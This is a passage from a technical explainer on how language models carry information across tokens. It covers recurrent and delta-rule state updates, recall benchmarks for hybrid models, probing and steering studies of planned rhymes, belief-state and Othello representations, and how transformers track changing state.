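These results show that a small state can hold information over a very long sequence if the model can identify what to store. Both tasks make this possible, because the filler never becomes relevant and the induction task has only one relevant token to store. A chat assistant usually can't identify in advance which parts of a conversation will matter later.

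Yang and colleagues point out that gates in older recurrent networks depended on the previous hidden state, while gates in modern ones depend only on the input, which makes parallel training possible. How strongly a modern layer writes a token therefore doesn't depend on what that layer has already stored. Higher layers can partly make up for this, because their inputs already contain information from the states of the layers below.

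### The delta rule and Gated DeltaNet

A gate on the whole state is a blunt way to forget. Go back to the state (3, 5), before the third pair, and suppose that the value for the key (1, 0) changes from 3 to 4. A running sum would give (7, 5), so the query would return 7. Mamba-2, the successor to Mamba, has the update

$$S_t = \alpha_t S_{t-1} + v_t k_t^\top$$

where $\alpha_t$ is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the input. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the new state is (5.5, 2.5). The query returns 5.5, which is still wrong, and the unrelated 5 has fallen by half. Setting $\alpha$ to 0 gives the correct 4 but erases the 5 completely.

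The delta rule, which dates from 1960, makes a more targeted change. Before writing, it looks up what the state currently returns for the new key. It then stores only the difference between that and the new value:

$$S_t = S_{t-1} + \beta_t\,(v_t - S_{t-1}k_t)\,k_t^\top$$

The write strength $\beta_t$ is usually between 0 and 1. When $\beta_t = 1$ and the key has length 1, the state after the update returns exactly $v_t$ for that key. In the example, the difference is 4 − 3 = 1, and the new state is (4, 5). The rule is also one step of gradient descent on the squared error $\tfrac12\|S k_t - v_t\|^2$, so the state can be thought of as a very small model that is trained further on each new token.

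Applied to the original three pairs, the rule gives a state of (3, 5) after the first two. For the third key, this state returns 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 5 = 5.8. The value to store is 7, so the rule adds only the difference, 1.2, multiplied by the key, and the state becomes (3.72, 5.96). The table compares the methods for all three queries, with the softmax scores again multiplied by 20.

| Method | Key (1, 0), stored 3 | Key (0, 1), stored 5 | Key (0.6, 0.8), stored 7 |
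|---|---|---|---|
| Running sum | 7.2 | 10.6 | 12.8 |
| Running sum with denominator | 4.5 | 5.9 | 5.3 |
| Delta rule, full strength | 3.72 | 5.96 | 7.00 |
| Softmax attention | 3.00 | 5.04 | 6.96 |

The delta rule stores the newest pair exactly but makes recall of the older ones slightly less accurate. If the pair with value 7 had come first, the final state would have been (3, 5), and its query would have returned 5.8. A better update rule couldn't have preserved all three values, because any two-number state that returns 3 and 5 for the other two keys must return 5.8 for this one, as long as the model reads the state with a dot product.

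DeltaNet, a linear-attention model that uses this rule, has the opposite problem from Mamba-2. It edits one association at a time and has no quick way to clear the state when the topic changes. Yang and colleagues therefore combined the two updates in Gated DeltaNet:

$$S_t = \alpha_t\,S_{t-1}\,(I - \beta_t k_t k_t^\top) + \beta_t v_t k_t^\top$$

The factor in parentheses removes what the state holds under the new key, the last term writes the new value, and $\alpha_t$ fades everything else. With $\alpha_t = 1$ this is the plain delta rule, and with $\alpha_t = 0$ the model starts afresh. (If $\beta_t$ can go up to 2, an update can also reverse the sign of what is stored, which according to *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) lets the model follow any system with finitely many states.)

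### Selecting at reading or at writing

According to Mozer and colleagues, a transformer keeps its history and often postpones selection until the information is needed, while a recurrent network filters information as it arrives.

Suppose a user mentions a peanut allergy, then asks for a noodle recipe half an hour later. A transformer with a full cache can compare the request with every earlier token, including those in the remark about peanuts. A Mamba-like model can use the remark only if it was written into the state strongly enough to last and every later update left it readable. If the gate was nearly shut at *allergic*, or if later conversation overwrote the association, the model can't recover the allergy from its state when the user asks for the recipe.

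Recurrent models also select when they read, but only from what their state still holds. In linear attention and Gated DeltaNet, the query picks out matching content from $S$, and Mamba's matrix $C$ depends on the current input.

Gu and Dao compare attention and recurrent models by how much they compress context. They write that attention "explicitly does not compress context at all", which makes it effective but inefficient, while a recurrent model's effectiveness depends on how well its state summarizes the context.

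Like the key-value cache, the fixed-size state can be recomputed from the text, but unlike the cache, it generally doesn't contain enough information to recover the text. Once a recurrent model has discarded the remark about peanuts, the remark can be recovered only from a copy of the transcript outside the network. Software with that copy could run the model over the conversation again with the request for a recipe placed first, so that the request can affect what the model retains from the rest.

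### Copying and recall

*Repeat After Me* (Jelassi et al., 2024) and *Zoology* (Arora et al., 2023) established recall as the weak point of recurrent language models. The first compared transformers with state space models at copying, and the second measured recall in efficient language models. Yang and colleagues cite both for the finding that transformers keep an advantage when the answer has to come from the context.

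Copying a random string is hard for a fixed-size state because the model can't leave out any part of the string, so the storage bound applies in full. But the bound can't explain failures at ordinary lengths. At 16 bits per number, the linear-attention version of GPT-2 small would have about 9.4 million bits of state, roughly 600 times the number needed to identify every token in a full context. These failures must come from how the models write to the state and read from it, and the needle tests by Yang and colleagues also suggest this.

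They trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, in sequences of about 4,000 tokens. They then hid one item in a long text and asked the models for it. In the easiest version, the surrounding text is repetitive and synthetic, so there is little else to remember. The other versions hide a number or a long random identifier among real essays. The table shows accuracy on texts of about 4,000 tokens.

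| Model | Synthetic text | Number in essays | Identifier in essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaNet | 99.0% | 18.6% | 22.4% |
| Mamba-2 | 65.4% | 56.2% | 4.6% |
| Gated DeltaNet | 91.4% | 92.2% | 27.6% |

DeltaNet never fades its state, so its accuracy is almost perfect when nothing else needs to be stored. In essays, irrelevant associations fill the state and accuracy drops sharply. Mamba-2 fades everything in its state, so it loses information even in the synthetic text. Gated DeltaNet does better than both in the essays, but its accuracy on the hidden number falls to 29.6% at 8,000 tokens. All three models fail to retrieve the identifier at 4,000 tokens, which is consistent with the idea that longer and less predictable values are harder to store.

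The same researchers compared the models with a transformer on six retrieval tasks that used real documents, cut to 2,000 tokens. The transformer averaged 37.0% and Gated DeltaNet 30.6%, but the gap varied a lot between tasks. The transformer scored 52.2% on FDA against Gated DeltaNet's 23.7%, while Gated DeltaNet was slightly ahead on TriviaQA. Gated DeltaNet did better on common-sense questions, averaging 55.3% against 52.3%. So a recurrent model can match or beat a transformer of the same size in general quality and still be worse at finding things in its context.

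The gap has narrowed since Gated DeltaNet came out in 2024, but it hasn't closed. *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention* (2026) measured how well models predict tokens they could recall from earlier in the same ordinary web text. When the earlier occurrence was fewer than 512 tokens back, four linear designs had losses 0.07 to 0.15 nats higher than softmax attention, which makes the typical probability of the right token about 7% to 14% lower. At longer distances, a training scheme called Repeat reduced the linear models' loss by 0.10 to 0.19 nats, but all four still did worse than a softmax model with standard training.

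That improvement suggests that ordinary training leaves some of a recurrent state's capacity unused. However, two of the training schemes also helped softmax attention, lowering its loss on long-distance recall by 0.35 and 0.37 nats, and it still performed better than every linear model trained in the same way.

### Hybrid models

Hybrid models combine many recurrent layers with a few softmax attention layers. Only the softmax layers need a growing cache, so a model with three recurrent layers for each softmax layer needs about a quarter of the cache memory of an all-softmax model.

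Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention*, trained 72 models to study how many softmax layers a model needs. The models used six linear designs and several ratios of linear to softmax layers, and had up to 1.3 billion parameters. The researchers measured general ability on standard language benchmarks, and recall on RULER, a set of tests that includes retrieval and question answering over long texts. The table gives averages over the designs, but the recall column excludes two designs that could recall almost nothing.

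| Linear layers per softmax layer | Language benchmarks | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Linear layers only | 0.472 | 0.256 |
| 24 | 0.476 | 0.338 |
| 12 | 0.478 | 0.340 |
| 6 | 0.480 | 0.390 |
| 3 | 0.479 | 0.397 |

As the share of softmax layers grows, the language scores hardly change, while recall approaches the transformer's 0.423. Wang and colleagues write that going from 24:1 to 3:1 nearly doubles recall, but their averages rise by about 17%. The largest gain comes from moving from no softmax layers to some. The individual results are also noisy. For example, DeltaNet scored 0.417 at 24:1 and only 0.352 at 12:1.

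The choice of recurrent layer matters too. Gated DeltaNet at 3:1 reached 0.440 in its best version, slightly above the transformer. RetNet, which fades its state at a fixed rate regardless of the input, had almost no recall even with softmax layers added. This suggests that the softmax layers don't do all of the retrieval. These were small models with a context of 4,096 tokens, so the best ratio may differ in larger ones.

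Open models vary in their ratio of linear to softmax layers. *Every Attention Matters* (2025) reports seven linear layers per softmax layer for Ring-flash-linear-2.0 and four for Ring-mini-linear-2.0. It says the larger ratio works well when a lot of computing power is available for training, and that hybrids can surpass pure softmax models at retrieval. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (Zeng, Feng and Chen, 2026) lists two newer families. Qwen3.5 has three Gated DeltaNet layers per softmax layer, while IBM's Granite-4.0-H has 36 Mamba-2 layers and four softmax layers, a ratio of nine to one.

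Researchers usually attribute retrieval in these models to the softmax layers. *Attention Amnesia in Hybrid LLMs* (2026) cites several studies in which long-range recall depended mostly on a subset of softmax layers, and recurrent layers could replace most of the other softmax layers with little loss. To find out what the recurrent layers contribute, Zeng and colleagues gave each model a dictionary of eight pairs, such as *mango=wood*, and asked for the value of one key.

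In Qwen3.5-9B, retrieval first appears at one particular softmax layer. When Zeng and colleagues removed that layer and every layer above it, the model performed at chance. The three Gated DeltaNet layers just before that softmax layer control which entry the model looks up. Zeng and colleagues ran two prompts with the same dictionary but different questions, and copied the recurrent state of those three layers from one run into the other just before the last token. In 99% of cases, the model then answered the question from the prompt the state came from. Copying the states of the other recurrent blocks they tried had no effect, and neither did copying only the last token's input to the three layers.

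So the softmax layer does the lookup, but the recurrent state determines the query. The second observer's claim about the peanuts, that some internal state determined what to look for, is almost literally true of this hybrid, even though the state can still be recomputed from the tokens.

The test provides little evidence about long-term memory in the recurrent state. The prompt ends with the start of an answer, *The value of mango is*, so the state needs to hold the key for only a couple of tokens. The query also has more than one source. When Zeng and colleagues switched off the three recurrent layers instead of changing their state, Qwen3.5-9B still answered correctly because later softmax layers made up for the loss. In the smallest Granite model, nothing made up for the loss, and accuracy fell to zero.

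The mechanism doesn't seem to depend on one kind of recurrent layer. Zeng and colleagues replaced the corresponding Mamba-2 blocks in a 7-billion-parameter Granite model with the Gated DeltaNet block from Qwen3.5-9B, using fitted linear maps to translate between the two models' vectors. Accuracy was 94%, compared with zero when they removed the blocks without replacing them. In larger models, the mechanism is spread across more blocks. In Qwen3.5-27B, changing any single block didn't redirect the answer, but changing several together did in 98% of cases.

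## What stored vectors hold beyond the text

The key-value cache adds no information to the tokens, but its vectors can hold results the model has computed from them. The induction circuit, for example, depends on a vector at *leys* that records which token came before it. A vector could also hold a conclusion that took many layers to reach, such as which sense of *bank* applies in a sentence, or which word should end the next line of a poem. If the model uses such conclusions when it processes later tokens, the cache is partly what people mean by internal state; otherwise, it is closer to an index.

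### Decoding, intervening and reading later

The easiest evidence to get comes from decoding, in which researchers train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict some property from the model's vectors. If the probe works on new examples, the vectors contain the information in a form the probe can extract, but the model may never use it. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict many of the model's future tokens, but the task requires no planning.

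In *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how long before stating an answer a model settles on it. They asked Qwen3-4B questions such as whether the sum of four numbers is even, and required a five-line reply with the verdict at the end. At each token before the verdict, they calculated the probabilities the model would assign to "yes" and "no" if it answered there. They counted the preference as settled once the model gave one answer at least 88% of the combined probability and never switched afterward. On average, this happened 17 to 31 tokens before the answer appeared. In a task where the model was right 84% of the time, the settled preference matched its eventual answer even when that answer was wrong.

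A linear probe could recover the preference from a single vector, with correlations of about 0.93 to 0.96. When Zhang and colleagues altered the vectors, the preference shifted, but the final answer didn't reliably change. The model may recompute the preference at every token from the lines it has written so far.

Decoding can also mislead when the text has changed. Wang, Isola and Cheung (2026), in *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)*, asked Qwen3-14B to imagine scenes described in captions. They then compared how the model's vectors grouped the captions with how an image model grouped the pictures. The agreement was 0.410 for vectors averaged over the generated tokens and 0.184 for vectors averaged over the prompt. But the generated descriptions add facts from the model's weights to the text, so some of the improvement probably comes from the new words.

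Researchers get stronger evidence by changing a vector and observing whether the model behaves differently. A change at the last position, just before the output, can show that the network uses what it is currently computing, but not that it carried anything over from an earlier step. To show that it did, researchers have to change a vector at an earlier position, keep every token the same, and find an effect on later output.

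The vector at *fright* encodes the word itself, so replacing it with the vector for *wing* may affect later tokens much as editing the word would. Finding a conclusion at a position whose own token carries no information about it, such as a line break, is stronger evidence that stored vectors hold more than the text.

### Preparation or by-product

Training gives the network a reason to store useful conclusions. Because later positions read earlier vectors through attention, changing the computation at position $i$ can reduce the prediction error at a later position $j$. If $\ell_j$ is the error at position $j$ and $\theta_i$ stands for the weights as position $i$ uses them, the gradient that guides training is

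$$\nabla_\theta \ell = \sum_i \sum_{j \ge i} \nabla_{\theta_i}\, \ell_j$$

The terms with $j > i$ reward preparation for later tokens. In *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) asked how much these terms matter. They distinguished pre-caching, where the network computes something irrelevant to the next token because it will help later, from breadcrumbs, where the computation that helps with the next token also happens to help later. To separate the two, they trained "myopic" models without the terms for later positions. A myopic model can still learn to read earlier vectors, but it isn't trained to make those vectors useful to later positions.

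They first built a task that rewards preparation. At each position, the network receives a random number $x_n$ and a switch $z_n$ that is 0 or 1, and has to output

$$y_n = z_n \sum_{i=1}^{10} \sin(10\,x_{n-i}) + (1 - z_n)\,x_n$$

The answer is the current number when the switch is off, and the sum of $\sin(10x)$ over the previous ten numbers when it is on. The answer at position $n$ never depends on $\sin(10x_n)$, but a two-layer transformer can compute that value there in the first layer, so that a later position only has to add up ten stored results in the second.

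The ordinary networks appeared to do this. After the first layer, probes could recover each position's own sine from its vector, but none of the sines from earlier positions. After the second layer, they could recover those too. The probes were linear, so they couldn't have calculated the sines from the raw numbers.

When the switch was on 1% of the time, the ordinary network's error was 0.096 and the myopic network's was 1.10, not much better than the 1.26 from always answering zero. The ordinary network computed the sines even though each had about a 90% chance of never being useful ($0.99^{10} \approx 0.90$).

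The result was different for ordinary language, where Wu and colleagues trained models with the architecture of GPT-2 small from scratch on passages of 64 tokens. The loss was 3.28 with ordinary training, 3.40 with myopic training, and 5.33 for a model that couldn't read earlier positions at all. The myopic model kept about 94% of the benefit of reading earlier positions, which suggests that most of what these small models store is a by-product.

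Later tokens can use such a by-product just as well as a result the network was trained to store for them. For example, if the network works out that *bank* means a river bank in order to predict the next word, a token 50 positions later can use that conclusion too. The experiment shows why the vectors are useful, but not how much computation later tokens avoid by reading them.

In the same study, the gap between ordinary and myopic training grew with model size among Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. Wu and colleagues started the Pythia runs from trained models, so their results aren't directly comparable with the GPT-2 results. All of these models are old, and passages of 64 tokens allow little long-range preparation.

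Later work suggests that the task matters as well as the size. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) estimated how much information a model's computation over the prompt contains about its future tokens. On a grammar task, most of this information concerned the next few tokens, while on a path-finding task the amount stayed high for tokens further ahead. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) trained probes to predict tokens in general text. In all three models they tried, the probes' predictions eight tokens ahead were no better than guesses based on word frequencies. Rhyming poetry is a better place to look for information about distant tokens, because the end of one line constrains a word many tokens later.

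### Planned rhymes

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a 2024 model, completes a couplet that begins *He saw a carrot and had to grab it*. The model continued with *His hunger was like a starving rabbit*. One possibility is that the model improvises, looking for a rhyme only when it reaches the end of the line.

To find out, they trained a second network to imitate the model's feedforward sublayers using 30 million features, components that often correspond to a recognizable concept. At the line break, before the model wrote the second line, features for *rabbit* and *habit* were active. The *rabbit* features also influenced the choice of *like* in the middle of the second line. When the researchers suppressed the *rabbit* features, the model wrote a different line ending in *habit*.

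Lindsey and colleagues then suppressed both words and added a feature for *green* at each position in turn. Only the change at the line break affected the final word. In a random sample of 25 poems, adding a feature for *rabbit* or *green* made the line end with that word in 70% of cases. One of the altered lines was *And all the world is wet and green*.

This is good evidence that later tokens use a conclusion stored at an earlier position, since a line break doesn't contain the word *rabbit*. In the tests where the model wrote the whole line, some of the effect may have come through the visible words instead, because a changed opening makes some endings more natural. The researchers found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. They say that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they have tried, and that the published cases are successes.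 Outsiders can't repeat the experiment because the model is proprietary.

Several groups have since looked for the same kind of planning in open models. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, tested 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They took the average difference between vectors from lines with two different rhymes, multiplied it by 1.5, and added it at a single token. Without steering, Gemma 2 9B followed *Whispers of freedom found in a bird's wing* with *Soaring above where true joy will sing*. Steered toward *-ight*, it wrote *Soaring above bathed in a golden light*. They conclude that implicit planning is universal in models with at least a billion parameters.

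That conclusion seems too strong. Maar and colleagues could steer either at the line break or at the last word before it, and Ma and Rui report that steering worked at the last word in most of the open models. A model that attends to *wing* whenever it uses the rhyme would respond to steering there without having planned anything. Maar and colleagues also removed the first line and the final word, and the models filled in a word with the intended rhyme more often than chance. The words before the rhyme therefore do lead toward it, but a model could produce them by attending to *wing* before every word.

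Ma and Rui compared decoding and intervention at the line break. In the largest model of each of three families, a probe there predicted the coming rhyme much better than probes at later positions did. They then ran the model on a couplet with a different rhyme, copied its vector at the line break into the original run, and measured how often the second line took the new rhyme. In Gemma 3 27B, this happened in up to 63% of samples (95% interval 48% to 78%). In Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B, it almost never happened, although replacing the vector at the last word worked well. In those two models, the vector at the line break contained the rhyme, but the model didn't use it there. Size alone can't explain the difference, since Llama is the largest of the three.

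In Gemma 3 27B, information about the rhyme reached the line break through a few attention heads in layers 28 and 30, three of which placed at least 95% of their attention on the line's last word. When Ma and Rui replaced only the information that five heads carried from that word, the rhyme changed in 57% of samples. Replacing any single head's contribution had no measurable effect. But the test measured only whether the rhyme sound changed, so the line break may hold just the sound *-ight*, copied from the last word, rather than a chosen word such as *night*.

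For smaller models, the evidence is mostly negative. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, 2026) initially reported replicating Anthropic's result in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. An intervention raised the probability of a new rhyme word from nearly zero to 0.457. But it was applied at the last position in the prompt, directly before the rhyme word, so it acted on the next token and no information had to be carried to a later position. According to a July 2026 correction, the line break has no causal effect in these models.

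*Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) then tested the line break in open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. Adding a rhyme word's feature at the line break made that word the *first* word of the new line in 703 of 720 samples and did not change the rhyme. Jacopin also replaced the entire vector at the line break, in every layer, with one from a poem with a different rhyme. The rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement. He calls this a boundary condition rather than a refutation, which seems right given how small the models are.

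| Model | Tested by | Sign of the coming rhyme at the line break | Effect of changing the line break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Lindsey and colleagues | Yes, in about half of the poems | Line ended with the injected word in 70% of 25 poems |
| Gemma 3 27B | Ma and Rui | Yes | New rhyme in up to 63% of samples |
| Qwen3 32B | Ma and Rui | Yes | Almost none |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Ma and Rui | Yes | Almost none |
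| Open models, 0.6B to 2.6B | Jacopin | Not found | New rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, against 4 without the change |

Hanna and Ameisen set a stricter criterion for planning than any of these tests. The stored representation of a word must cause the model both to produce that word later and to write a context that suits it. They studied Qwen3 models with up to 14 billion parameters. In the simplest test, the model has to continue *Someone who handles financial records is* with *an*, because the word after it will be *accountant*. The smallest models always chose *a*, while the 14-billion-parameter model usually chose *an*. Features for *accountant* were active at *is*, and suppressing them made the model worse at choosing *an*. This is planning one word ahead, within one forward pass. The model could work out *accountant* again at the next token, so the test doesn't show that it has to remember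 the plan.

They found less planning in couplets. When they changed the rhyme features at the end of the first line, the larger models switched to the new rhyme in about 40% of cases, while these models ordinarily rhyme about 60% of the time. But the new line didn't lead up to the new rhyme. With the rhyme features still altered, the model was just as likely to produce that rhyme after its original line.

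The mechanism they describe explains why. The model writes most of the second line with little planning. Near its end, features that detect the approaching end of a line direct attention back to the end of the first line, where features for a sound such as *-ayed* are stored. The model copies the sound across and then finds a word that fits it. These models look up the rhyme late, as improvisation would suggest, but the information they look up is already partly processed, because the token's ID number doesn't encode its pronunciation and the model had to work out the sound of *stayed*.

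### A prefilled word

The rhyme experiments show an effect on later words. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2025) tested for an effect on what a model reports about its own earlier output. The experiment used prefilling, in which someone other than the model writes part of its reply. For example, the model reads a sentence about a crooked painting, and the experimenter fills in *bread* as its response. When asked whether it meant to say that, the model usually answers that the word was an accident.

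Lindsey then added a vector representing bread to the model's activations at positions before the prefilled word. The model became more likely to accept *bread* as intended, and could make up a reason for having said it. The text in the context was the same, so the difference must have come from the altered vectors at earlier positions. The model's answer therefore doesn't depend only on rereading the text and noticing that *bread* is out of place.

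It is less clear whether the altered vectors amount to a stored intention. Adding bread to the earlier activations may only make *bread* look relevant to the conversation, as an earlier remark about baking would. The model could then rate the word as plausible without any stored intention to say it.

The experiment also produces two runs that differ even though their tokens are identical. They differ only because an experimenter intervened inside the network, so the experiment doesn't show that a model has private state of its own.

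### Belief states and Othello boards

Some decoded contents look even more like state in the ordinary sense. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in Their Residual Stream*, Shai and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on symbols from sources with hidden conditions. An observer of such a source can keep a belief state, which assigns a probability to each condition, and update it after every symbol.

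The even process, whose condition A emits 0 or 1 and whose condition B always emits 1, gives a simple example. Let $p$ be the probability that the source is in A. When a 1 arrives, the correct update is

$$p' = \frac{1-p}{(1-p) + p/2}$$

Before seeing any output, an observer should set $p$ to 2/3, the share of time the source spends in A. After one 1, $p$ is 1/2, and after a second it is 2/3 again. After the first 0, the observer knows the source is in A, because only A can emit a 0 and the source then stays in A. From then on, $p$ is always 0 or 1 and flips with each 1.

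With three hidden conditions, a belief state is a point in a triangle. Shai and colleagues used one such source whose possible belief states form a fractal, and found a linear map from the residual stream that reproduces it. In another source, different belief states can give the same probabilities for the next symbol, but the network's vectors, taken together across all layers, still distinguish them. So the vectors contain information about later symbols as well as the next one.

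Decoding $p$ at every position doesn't show that the network carries $p$ along and applies the update at each step. Mozer and colleagues include this work among cases in which a network can replace a long series of updates with a single calculation, $g$, that takes the starting state and all the inputs at once. For the even process, $g$ only has to find the last 0 and determine whether the number of 1s after it is even or odd. A network that computes $g$ afresh at each position would contain the right belief state everywhere without ever reading the previous one.

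Networks trained on Othello give stronger evidence for the same point. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer to predict legal next moves from lists of moves, without showing it a board or telling it the rules. Probes could still decode which squares were empty and which color held the others. The internal board also passed the test of intervention. When the researchers altered it, the network's predictions changed to moves that would be legal on the altered board. As Ma and Rui note, Nanda and colleagues (2023) then showed that the representation is linear.

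The network had eight layers, and an Othello game can have 60 moves. If the network computed each board from the board at the previous position, it could make at most eight updates in a row, one per layer, so later in the game it must combine many moves at once. At each position, attention can gather the earlier moves, and the layers can compute from them which player holds each square.

Nanda and colleagues also found that the network labels pieces relative to the player whose turn it is. A square labeled "mine" at one move becomes "yours" at the next even if nothing happens to it, so the network couldn't reuse the old board unchanged. Altering the board at move 20 and observing the prediction made there shows only that the network uses the board at that move. To show that it carries the board forward, one would have to find the same alteration in the board at move 21.

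### What a stored result saves

A network that recomputes its conclusions at every position may still rely partly on stored intermediate results, as in the task with sines. How much this helps depends on how many layers each step takes.

Suppose a conclusion takes $d$ layers to reach at an earlier position, and a later token needs it after $m$ of its own $L$ layers. The attention in layer $m+1$ can read what earlier positions contained after $m$ layers. The later token can therefore get the conclusion in one step if

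$$d \le m < L$$

If the token instead has to start working it out at that point, it needs

$$m + d \le L$$

Suppose a 12-layer model needs six layers to compute a conclusion from the text. If an earlier token's stored vector already contains that conclusion, a later token that needs it after layer 8 can read it in layer 9. Computing it from there would take until layer 14, two layers past the end of the model. The stored vector holds no information that can't be derived from the text, but it makes the conclusion available when too few layers remain to compute it.

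A token could avoid this problem by starting every calculation it might need in its first layer, but its vector and feedforward sublayers have limited room. In the task with sines, a network without stored results has to calculate ten sines at one position, while the ordinary network calculates one at each position and adds them up later. The rhyming circuit in Qwen3 also has its rhyme sound ready by the time the model detects that the line is about to end.

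By the same arithmetic, a stored conclusion can form too late to help a later token. Mozer and colleagues describe a 2025 conversation with Gemini 2.5 Flash in which Fred takes a day off, gets out his fishing pole and drives to the bank. The model treated this as a river bank when advising him on footwear, but when asked whether he would find an ATM there, it said that was highly likely. They explain the mistake using work by Lepori and colleagues on Gemma 2 9B, which found that the vector at *bank* is ambiguous in the shallow layers and clearly represents a river bank only deeper in the network. If the ambiguity is resolved in the sixth layer, a later token can't read the result in its first six layers, and by the seventh it may already have connected *bank* with *ATM*. Mozer and colleagues add that the model sometimes answered correctly and that newer models make this mistake much less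 often.

The software can recompute a cached vector by running the whole network again over all the earlier tokens, but the current token's single pass through the layers can't repeat that work. Anything that requires more depth than those layers allow depends on results already computed at earlier positions.

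## How transformers follow things that change

Transformers can learn to track something through more changes than they have layers, because the updates don't have to happen one after another. Suppose someone hides a ball under one of three cups and then swaps pairs of cups 100 times. The ball's position after each swap depends on where it was before, so following it one swap at a time takes 100 updates in a row. GPT-2 small can make at most 12 updates in a row, one per layer, but transformers of about that size can learn to report the arrangement after every swap without writing anything down along the way.

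### Combining changes in pairs

Parity is the easiest case. Take the bits 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0. The parity machine reads them from left to right and updates its stored bit each time. Another method is to split them into four pairs and find the parity of each pair, which gives 1, 0, 0, 1. Pairing those results the same way gives 1, 1, and then 0, so the number of 1s is even. Eight bits take only three rounds, because the pairs within a round don't depend on each other. Each extra round doubles the number of bits that can be handled, so ten rounds are enough for 1,024 bits, as many as GPT-2 small's context can hold.

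A language model needs the running answer at every position. It can compute them all in the same three rounds if each position combines its result with the result one position back, then two back, then four back. A position with nothing that far back keeps its result unchanged.

| | | | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Round 1, one back | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
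| Round 2, two back | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Round 3, four back | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The last row is the correct running parity. A transformer can do each round in one layer, where an attention head fetches the earlier result and the feedforward sublayer combines it with the position's own result.

This method mostly recomputes the answer from the history. The eighth position uses one earlier answer, the parity after four bits, and corrects it for the four bits since. It doesn't use the seventh position's finished answer, which isn't ready until the same round.

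Cups are harder because the order of the swaps matters. Let L swap the left and middle cups and R swap the middle and right ones. If the ball starts on the left, L followed by R takes it to the right, while R followed by L takes it to the middle. The swaps can still be combined in pairs. Suppose the sequence is L, R, L, R. The first two swaps together move a ball on the left to the right, one in the middle to the left, and one on the right to the middle. The last two do the same. Together, the two pairs take a ball on the left to the right and then to the middle, which is also where it ends up if the swaps are followed one at a time.

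Someone who saw only the last two swaps could have worked out their joint effect without knowing where the ball was. Mathematicians call the property behind this associativity. If $ab$ means $a$ followed by $b$, then

$$((ab)c)d = (ab)(cd)$$

The grouping can change as long as the order stays the same. For parity, the order doesn't matter either.

Carrying out one change after another is always associative, so the changes can be regrouped, but regrouping saves time only if the joint effect of many changes is easy to store. Three cups can be arranged in only six ways, so any 100 swaps have one of six joint effects. By contrast, the joint effect of 100 steps of an ordinary recurrent network is usually about as complicated as the steps themselves.

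Gated recurrent models are built to avoid that problem. *Dynamical Memory Transformer* (2026) works through the update $h_t = a_t h_{t-1} + b_t$. If one step halves the state and adds 4, and the next halves it and adds 1, the two together divide it by 4 and add 3, which is again one multiplication and one addition. Such a model can therefore group its steps into a tree during training.

### Shortcuts to automata

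Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, applied this idea to transformers. They proved that a transformer can follow any machine with finitely many states using a number of layers that grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. They call a solution a shortcut if it needs far fewer layers than the sequence has steps. The transformer's vectors represent what each input does to every possible state. For the countdown in the window machine, an input of 1 sends every value to 2, while an input of 0 sends 2 to 1 and both 1 and 0 to 0. Each input's effect is a small table, and combining two of these tables gives another of the same size.

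Some machines have even shorter shortcuts. A single layer can compute parity if one head attends equally to all the bits, which gives the share of 1s and therefore their number. The feedforward sublayer then only has to compute whether that number is odd.

To see whether training finds such solutions, the researchers trained networks similar to GPT-2, with 1 to 16 layers, on 19 machines and random sequences of 100 inputs. For every machine, the best network was right more than 99% of the time on new sequences. Memorization can't explain this, because training included at most a million sequences out of at least $2^{100}$. But these results are the best of 20 attempts, and training was unstable, with some runs getting worse after they had learned the task.

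The parity networks had trained on bits that were equally likely to be 0 or 1, so nearly all their sequences contained between 35 and 65 ones. When Liu and colleagues changed the proportion of 1s, accuracy fell, especially for counts that were rare in training. Longer sequences also caused errors. An LSTM, an older recurrent network with gates, made no errors in either test. The transformers' errors are what one would expect from a network that counts the 1s and has learned separately for each number whether it is odd. A network that flips one stored bit at each 1 would not depend on the count. The transformers became reliable when Liu and colleagues trained them to write out each intermediate state and rely mainly on recent tokens.

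### What networks trained on swaps learn

Liu and colleagues looked at attention patterns in a few networks but didn't claim to know which procedure the networks used in general. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, tried to identify it. They used the cup game with three or five objects. Each token rearranges the objects, and the network must give the current arrangement after each token. They chose this task partly because many other tracking problems can be translated into the five-object version. In most runs, they took a Pythia model with 160 million parameters that had been pretrained on ordinary text and trained it further on sequences of 100 rearrangements.

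They first worked out what several possible procedures would look like from inside.

| Procedure | Correct arrangements available after $l$ layers | Odd or even available |
|---|---|---|
| One update per layer | First $l$ positions | No earlier than the arrangement |
| All at once | Every position, after a fixed number of layers | Every position, after a fixed number of layers |
| Combining in pairs | First $2^l$ positions | No earlier than the arrangement |
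| Parity first, then pairs | First $2^l$ positions | Every position, in early layers |

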